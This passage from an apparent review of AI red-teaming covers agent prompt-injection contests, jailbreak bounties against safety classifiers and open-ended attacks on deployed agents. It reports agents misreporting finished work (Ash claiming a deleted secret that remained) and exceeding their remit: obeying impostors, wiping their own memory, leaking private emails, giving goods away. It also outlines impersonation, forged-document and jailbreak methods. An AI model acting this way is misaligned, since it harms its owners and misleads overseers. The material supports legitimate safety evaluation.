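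Many attacks did not work reliably on the model they had first broken. Dziemian and colleagues scored each attack only once in the contest, and they acknowledge that a single run may be unreliable. Ranking models therefore requires repeated runs, especially when their scores are close.

### Capability and resistance

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but with only 13 models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. It would have to reach about −0.55 to pass the usual test of significance, so a moderate link is still possible.

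Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones did resist attacks better, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the way a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are. In 2025, Zou and colleagues had similarly found that attack success rates differed substantially between o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability.

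Giving a model time to reason before it acts had a small and uneven effect on its resistance to attacks. In 2025 it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In the later reruns, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. Companies have since replaced the leading models in both contests, so the rankings are out of date. The weak link between a model's ability and its resistance is still a good reason to test each new model separately.

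### A larger prize and a smaller pool of attackers

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its contest website, with the $300,000 challenge mentioned earlier, which again concerned indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the prize pool the company's largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded it, Kahn reports, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

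The rules now also cover the agents' own behavior. A person must be in control of each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. The company also attacks its own test environments to see whether an agent could escape. The public contests use models with their safeguards in place, but for some private tests Gray Swan removes the safeguards and admits only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

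Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the 2024 contest, clever attackers could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up the web page or file that the agent will come across. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people involved. To that end, the new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates.

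In the 2026 contest, a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the groups each had a single author. One of these single-author groups worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models would have looked safer. The results of a contest with hundreds of entrants may therefore depend on a few dozen people, and a later fall in successes could mean that models had improved or that those people had stopped taking part.

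Companies are also turning to automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. OpenAI says it built the model because existing red-teaming methods could not keep pace and its latest models had already reached the ceiling on common robustness tests.

### How instructions shape what attackers find

Feffer and colleagues tested 45 versions of instructions, and their results suggest that whoever writes the instructions for a contest also influences what it finds. They began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of these, and programs did in the other 190. The instructions ranged from one line asking the attacker to make the AI behave badly to several hundred words of rules and strategies. Some defined harm in detail, while others did not define it at all.

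The researchers took five real sets of instructions, including those from the UK institute's 2025 contest, and had an AI model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest version for one kind mentioned only "physical harm", the middle one mentioned loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison. After discarding failed responses, they had 20,812 results.

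| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition of harm may trigger the attacker's own tendency to refuse. But the researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions. The five original texts already differed in whether they had them, so something else about those texts could explain the difference. The evidence on how specifically to name a harm is better, because the researchers varied that deliberately.

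Attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded most often with the most specific instructions, but attacks aimed at physical harm or harm to people's autonomy became steadily less successful as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the target models, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest wording and 5.3% with the narrowest, probably because the model's developers had trained it to refuse well-known dangers. An organiser who asks only about well-known dangers could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

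Because the attackers were AI models, any effect on human contestants is an inference. It's plausible, since psychologists know that the wording of a problem changes people's decisions. But people don't usually refuse to attack a model because the instructions defined harm too clearly, and a contestant with money at stake may pay more attention to the scoring rules than to the wording of the task. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger AI attacker, which makes the results more convincing for automated testing but not for human contests.

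### The charge of security theatre

An earlier survey by the same lead author, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and 104 research papers. It questioned whether red teaming deserved the trust that governments and companies were placing in it, and argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. People used "red teaming" for very different activities, and no standard required them to report what they had tested or what it cost. Crowds with limited time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce. None of the six exercises led a company to hold back a model, and it was often unclear whether anyone had fixed the problems found.

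The two agent contests address part of this criticism. Their organisers set specific goals in advance, defined success for each scenario, and published the number of attempts and many of the limitations. Follow-up is still weak, because although companies received the attacks on their own models (the organisers kept most of the texts from the public), the published results don't trace any attack to a repair. Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added after the contest, failed against 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment doesn't show that the contest caused this improvement.

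Follow-up is difficult partly because a company may have thousands of successful attacks and still not know why they work or what to change. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests a long list of attacks can be of little use. Researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, and one found 7,132 successful attacks while the other found 4,282. They then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with new attacks. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks had mostly reworded a few tricks. A gap of eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

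Contest organisers face the same risk when they count breaks. Gray Swan's rule of one point per behaviour and model limits repetition within each scenario, but entrants can still earn points by using the same trick in every scenario. The researchers in Zorz's report gave their attack tool an extra reward for using a technique that was new to it. A contest could do something similar, although judges would have to agree on what counts as a new technique.

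Defenders can sometimes make good use of an attack without fully understanding it. Chen and colleagues found that 78% of break-ins to Tensor Trust accounts led to a changed defence when the owner returned within a week. Similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against those players, relative to other defenders. This is encouraging, but it covers only attacks resembling one the player had already seen. The repairs to KataGo stopped familiar attacks but failed against new ones.

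The contests did establish some things that a fixed test could not. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually defeat it, even when it has passed fixed tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the 2026 contest, argues similarly in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that evaluators need people who keep changing their methods, because real attackers do. CAISI also planned to use the contest's data to improve its own tests. Despite its criticisms, the 2024 survey found that in all six exercises red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

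The contests also produced some clues about why attacks succeed. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on nearly all the others, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that such attacks exploit something basic in how models learn to follow instructions. That guess is reasonable and fits the finding that a few templates worked on several companies' models. But nobody in the contest tested it by changing how a model learns to follow instructions and checking whether the attacks stopped working. Contestants had no access to the models' internals, and most would have had no reason to investigate them when they could earn points in other ways.

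Organisers of a later DEF CON contest wanted more than successful attacks. They asked for major flaws that were missing from the model card, a developer's published description of what a model is supposed to do. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission, contrasts this with the one-off jailbreaks of earlier years. To win, a contestant had to describe a general weakness and support it with evidence. Such a submission is closer to an explanation than a single successful prompt is, but judging it takes much more work than checking whether an agent sold the insulin.

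## Open-ended play with working AI agents

Contest organisers decide in advance which harms count, so entrants have little reason to look for others. People who simply play with a system have no such list, so they try things and follow up whatever looks interesting, often without knowing beforehand what a failure would look like.

### Why people attacked early chatbots for fun

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people quickly began posting ways to make it misbehave. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews predate the agents in this section and most of today's safeguards, so they are now mainly a record of how the hobby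 began.

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. One described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an hour or two trying variations. Many also worried about harm, and one wanted to show that companies had less control over their models than they believed. Some liked the attention on social media or hoped someone would hire them. The researchers recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so the sample probably leaves out anyone with worse motives.

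These people mostly learned a knack. One said that experience let him make "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Others talked about spells and demons, and one liked this vocabulary because it reminded him that he was playing with something he didn't understand. Particular attacks often stopped working within weeks, although the general approaches behind them lasted longer. Most of the interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or the models' answers, and many thought they should.

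### Six agents and twenty researchers

Three years later, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston played with agents in much the same spirit. The university's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* describes the project as a fun weekend experiment that became more serious as the results came in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when 20 AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents.

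The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, stored memories and chat services. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command and install software on its own virtual computer, and could rewrite the files that held its memories and instructions. The agents could send messages on the chat service Discord, and the researchers helped them set up email accounts. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and whom it was supposed to serve, but other people could message it too.

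Because the lab ran the agents, it could permit attacks on them itself. It invited its own researchers and interested collaborators to probe the agents however they liked, and kept the agents off personal computers. But an owner can't consent on behalf of everyone an agent might contact, and these agents could still reach people outside the exercise. Ash, one of the agents, posted on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, and named six researchers without their consent. After the two weeks ended, Shapira posed as Ash's owner and got it to email a made-up accusation against a named person to its entire contact list.

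Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases and five more in which the agents resisted. In one of the eleven, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and in another, ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server. Some cases involved no attacker. Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics kept breaking off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the company that supplied its model. In another case, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

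### Three cases and the assumptions behind them

**The secret email.** Shapira asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret from its owner. Ash agreed but soon revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email account. She approved this twice. The reset removed the email software's set-up from Ash's computer, and its owner had to restore the set-up by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

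It was a mistake to assume that an agent's report of a finished task would match the result. Ash had lost its own access to the message but had not deleted it. Shapira had originally set out to test whether Ash would tell its owner the secret, and Ash did fairly well on that narrow question.

The researchers gave Jarvis, an AI agent, a fictional owner and put a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the owner's emails. A researcher who was not the owner then contacted Jarvis, claiming to need help with an urgent project. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when the researcher asked for recent emails and their contents, Jarvis handed them over with the number and the bank details still in them.

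Jarvis refused a direct request for private information but let a stranger read emails containing it, because it didn't check what an ordinary-looking request would reveal. Anyone who had tried only the direct request could reasonably have concluded that Jarvis protected private information. The same researcher later asked Jarvis to change the bank account number in the stored emails. Jarvis had the technical access to do this but refused, despite several attempts to persuade it.

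**The false owner.** A researcher whom Ash already distrusted changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher, still using the false name, then opened a new private channel where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, wiped the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page of activity records from the lab behind the study, shows that Ash's memory then listed its name as "Amber". Ash got its old name back only in a separate session.

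The mistake here was to assume that a check the agent had made once would protect it the next time. This case comes closest to identifying a cause, because the researcher, the agent and the false name stayed the same between the two attempts. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which seems a sensible partial repair, but they don't report testing it. They also mention that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone found the version that worked.

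### An attempt the agents resisted

Gabriele Sarti, one of the researchers, emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner. He said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts, and told them to stop obeying the impostor. Both agents recognised this as a likely trick and refused.

The agents' reasons were weaker than the result suggests. They checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account whether it really belonged to the owner, but an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support. If the email had been true, the real owner would have had no way to convince them.

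Shapira and colleagues contrast this with a case in which a researcher reproached Ash for naming him in its public post. The researcher rejected each apology until Ash had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues suggest that Doug and Mira recognised a familiar kind of manipulation, while Ash gave way because it really had done something wrong. This is plausible, but Ash used a different model from Doug and Mira, which may explain the difference instead. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to try both approaches on both models.

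### The newsroom vending machine

The *Wall Street Journal* tested an AI shopkeeper with a small amount of real money at stake. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had already set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that they named Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that employees had spent months talking Claudius into bad deals but had begun to lose interest. Anthropic therefore invited the newspaper's journalists to try, partly because it wanted a hostile setting that it didn't control.

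*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the three-week test. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack, while Stern loaded the machine. According to the full article, which To Vima republished, Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero.

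Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By that point it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why the headline mentions a loss of only hundreds of dollars.

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched Claudius from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as its chief executive. The new version rejected price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. The designers had hoped the chief executive would catch Claudius's mistakes, but it used the same underlying model and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of the same blind spots.

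Anthropic had developed the second version through its own office tests, so it was not a response to what the journalists found. Those tests had also led Anthropic to give Claudius better stock records and make it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. In the office, adding the chief executive had reduced discounts by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In its account, Anthropic describes no repairs that resulted from the newsroom test. Logan Graham, who leads the company's red team, told Stern that everything that broke was something to fix.

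The explanations are also tentative. Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as its conversations grew longer, and Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made it too generous. Either could be right, but the published accounts describe no test that varied one factor while keeping the rest the same. Graham also said that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the one customers use, so the results are weak evidence of how easily people could manipulate the ordinary product.

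Another newsroom tested an Andon Labs agent in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, an agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The earlier test used fake board minutes, and Vendo's rejection of a forged letter doesn't show that agents can now spot those. The lost orders probably matter more to anyone planning to use such an agent, because a busy day could cause the same problem without an attacker.

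### Whether play finds what planned tests miss

These exercises give some evidence that play finds failures that planned tests miss. Many of the failures depended on a combination of people, tools and models. Ash's reset, for example, required a persistent stranger, a missing delete function and an email service that kept its own copy of the message. A tester who examined only the language model would have been unlikely to produce that combination. Anthropic gives a similar reason for running a real shop, saying that simulations "only get you so far".

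However, neither group reports first running a thorough planned test on the same agents, so nobody knows which failures such a test would have missed. Play can also miss failures. People used KataGo for years without exploiting its weakness with rings, which a deliberate computer search later found.

Ordinary use can also reveal failures that nobody planned to look for. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 358 security reports on the software site GitHub. The researchers closely analyzed 162 of the posts and 180 of the reports and found 59 kinds of weakness. Many of the people who posted may just have been trying to get their agents to work.

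Play is most convincing as a source of hypotheses. In one case, a false alarm led researchers to a real problem. The owner of two of the Northeastern agents saw them replying to each other over and over, panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers still thought an endless loop was worth testing for, and tried four times to cause one. In the first attempt, Ash watched its files for about three minutes and stopped sensibly. In the second, it left two programs running with no instruction to stop. The third produced six minutes of confusion, in which Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself. The fourth started a conversation that lasted at least nine days.

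Play can't show how common such a problem is. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and they did not document every failed attempt. Measuring rates takes a planned test, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues built one to complement studies like Shapira's (*ClawSafety*, 2026). They wrote 120 scenarios in which an OpenClaw agent comes across planted instructions in a file, an email or a web page, and ran each scenario three times on five models. The attacks succeeded in 40% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the researchers moved Claude to two other agent programs, the attacks' overall success rate rose to as much as 48.6%. That difference could partly be chance, but it fits the suspicion that the surrounding software affects how safely a model behaves.

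*ClawSafety*, the planned test, covers only some of what the players found. Its user is always honest and the attack arrives through one other channel, so it can't reproduce the cases in which the person chatting with the agent was the attacker. Someone could turn the false-owner case into a similar test fairly easily by varying the display name, the channel and the agent's access to earlier messages. Repeated reproaches that change with each of the agent's answers would be much harder to standardise.

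The original exercises would also be difficult to repeat. The agents' memories changed with every conversation, and the Northeastern researchers installed a new version of OpenClaw on 10 February, the day before the false-owner attack. Rerunning that attack exactly would require the same model, software and memory files. The newsroom test depended on a particular group of people who had been talking to Claudius, and to one another, for weeks.

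Players and their readers also tend to remember the best stories. The nine-day conversation, which sounds alarming, had used only about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing, roughly the length of a short novel. Shapira and colleagues write at one point that Ash deleted its owner's "entire mail server", but their detailed account shows that Ash erased only the set-up on its own computer. People are also more likely to remember the newsroom's fish than the short early period when Claudius dealt with a few colleagues and followed its rules.

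Good records let people correct such stories. The lab's activity page covers 335 sessions with three of the agents over 22 days. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* collects proposed corrections to the paper from people who have checked it against the logs, with a separate label for claims that the logs contradict. Most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed had no orderly system for their notes, but the Northeastern researchers could play freely because the software kept a record for them.

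## Company bounties for breaking safeguards

Companies that pay people to attack their safeguards allow less of this open-ended play. Anthropic has run several bounties for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bounties for successive versions have worked in roughly the same way, so their results can be compared over time to some extent.

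### The first bounty and the public demonstration

To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The first design had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway.

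*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and gave them ten forbidden questions. Payment depended on how many the participants got the model to answer, with up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

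No jailbreak got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers. One report seemed to succeed on all ten, but it relied on a software error that let users see a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the surrounding software, not the classifier. That is fair if the aim is to measure the classifier, but a criminal could still have used the error.

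The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Anthropic therefore built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the new classifiers, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough to pass that level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. (A chart in the announcement gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so people who failed at it may be missing from the total.)

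Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a user who complained that the community was doing the company's work "with no reward". On 5 February the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two people, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, partly because some questions required substantial changes to the method. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time.

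The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated users who kept setting them off. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

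### How the attacks changed the classifiers

Anthropic continued to test the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight.

Many of these attacks worked because each classifier judged its part of the conversation alone. An answer could look harmless until someone read it next to the request, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. This is one of the clearer cases in which researchers learned from a paid attack why a safeguard failed and then fixed it.

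The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Anthropic next used a classifier that needs little compute to screen everything and a more compute-intensive one to check whatever the first flagged. In the January 2026 version, the first stage is a "linear probe", a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block.

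| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

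Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 version, and one of them found the only high-risk flaw after 30 hours. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, the system flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal. That figure includes correctly flagged requests, so the rate of wrongly blocked requests must be lower, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Scientists probably make most of the wrongly blocked requests. The researchers noticed that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that doesn't show up in an average over all users.

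For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the marking schemes. It also raised the maximum payment from $25,000 to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. The payment changes make sense if the company mainly fears universal jailbreaks, but they also gave participants less reason to report partial successes, which may account for some of the fall in high-risk flaws.

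### What finding nothing proves

A search that finds no universal jailbreak can at best limit how easy they are to find. Suppose each hour of testing has the same small chance λ of producing one, independent of the other hours. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then about e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3, so after *T* hours without success, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/*T*. For 1,700 hours, the bound is 3/1,700, or about one universal jailbreak per 567 hours.

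That is less reassuring than it may sound, because ten people working eight hours a day would put in 567 hours in just over seven days. The result is consistent with a small, determined group finding a universal jailbreak in under two working weeks.

Comparing the versions by number of attempts leads to a similar conclusion. The oldest version in the table yielded four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. If the January 2026 version were no better, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.1 on average, with a 32% chance of finding none and about a 12% chance of finding no more than one high-risk flaw. The new version's design gives good reason to expect it to be stronger, but the bounty is weak evidence that it is.

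These calculations treat every hour as equally productive, but people differ enormously in skill. If only 5% of the 1,700 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, then only those 85 hours are evidence of what such people could do, and the bound for them is 3/85 per hour, or about one per 28 hours. If nobody capable took part, there is no bound. Anthropic's paper doesn't break the hours down by skill, so readers can't tell which of these figures is closer.

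Ten people who each give up after ten hours are unlikely to match one person who works for a hundred. Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version, and 100 hours to find the one against the exchange classifier. Estimates of total effort in the first bounty imply an average of 18 to 41 hours per active participant, and presumably many stopped well short of that.

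The public demonstration shows how misleading the simple bound can be. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days, and nobody passed all eight levels. At that point, the bound would have been at most one person passing all eight levels per 880 hours, with 95% confidence. Over the next two days, the rate was one per 264 hours. Participants had been learning all week, and the prizes may have drawn in better attackers or persuaded good ones to continue.

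In one of the bounties, participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions in a footnote, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Universal jailbreaks were therefore hard to find, as the bounty suggested, but the participants' failure to find one did not mean that none existed.

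### What expert testers found

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI says in its report on the model that the jailbreak took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious request the company had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

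Testers who succeed once every six hours on average have a 95% chance of succeeding within 18 hours. That is about 1% of the 1,700 hours spent on Anthropic's bounty, so a bounty could attract many hours of testing and still include too few from testers this effective. The comparison is only illustrative, since the institute was attacking another company's model and a different kind of safeguard.

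OpenAI changed its safeguards after the test, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside testers. As with KataGo's repairs, blocking known attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards will block new ones.

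OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security company Penligent, reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. Automated search evidently doesn't remove the need for skilled people. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that the institute reported.

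The evidence on Claude Fable 5 is easier to misread because Anthropic's bounty and the institute measured different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes several tests of its safeguards against cyberattacks.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
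| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another method | A jailbreak for one difficult task and others for simpler tasks |
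| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | None |

For the public bounty, which had run for about 1,000 hours by 5 June 2026, Anthropic therefore invited people to attack an older model with a similar set of safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. The older model had the same classifier but a different probe, because each probe has to suit the model whose activity it reads. Both successful attacks were on simpler tasks that defenders might also have reason to carry out.

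The system card reproduces the institute's account of its results word for word. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single requests for help with offensive tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, where it sometimes produced several harmful steps in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It also warned that the time taken did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. The "few hours" for Fable 5 therefore can't be compared directly with the "six hours" for GPT-5.5.

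Anthropic did not class the result as a universal jailbreak, which the system card defines as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The test tasks ranged from a few actions to long sequences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June as the company took the model offline, said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That sentence is consistent with what the institute reported, but it does not mention that government testers had got answers to harmful requests within hours.

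Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow but harmful, and universal. A minor jailbreak mostly gets past the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic writes that the jailbreaks reported so far are minor. If that includes the institute's attack, the label seems too mild, because the institute described malicious steps by an agent. But Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported by the public and other companies.

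Several differences could explain why the institute got further than the bounty. Participants in the bounty had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, which matter a good deal because automated tools had helped experts break the two-stage classifiers. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes the company as saying that these were mostly simple tasks and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

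Government testers have also had help that bounty participants normally lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust it. They were also in daily contact with the company at critical stages. Anthropic doesn't say whether the institute had the same help with Fable 5. The difference between the bounty and the institute is therefore partly due to access, and giving bounty participants better access might narrow it.

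An expert team can also record how long it took to break a system, which is more informative than whether it succeeded if every attempt succeeds. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that over six months the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies credits the increase to investment in safeguards, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

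### Who decides what counts as a break

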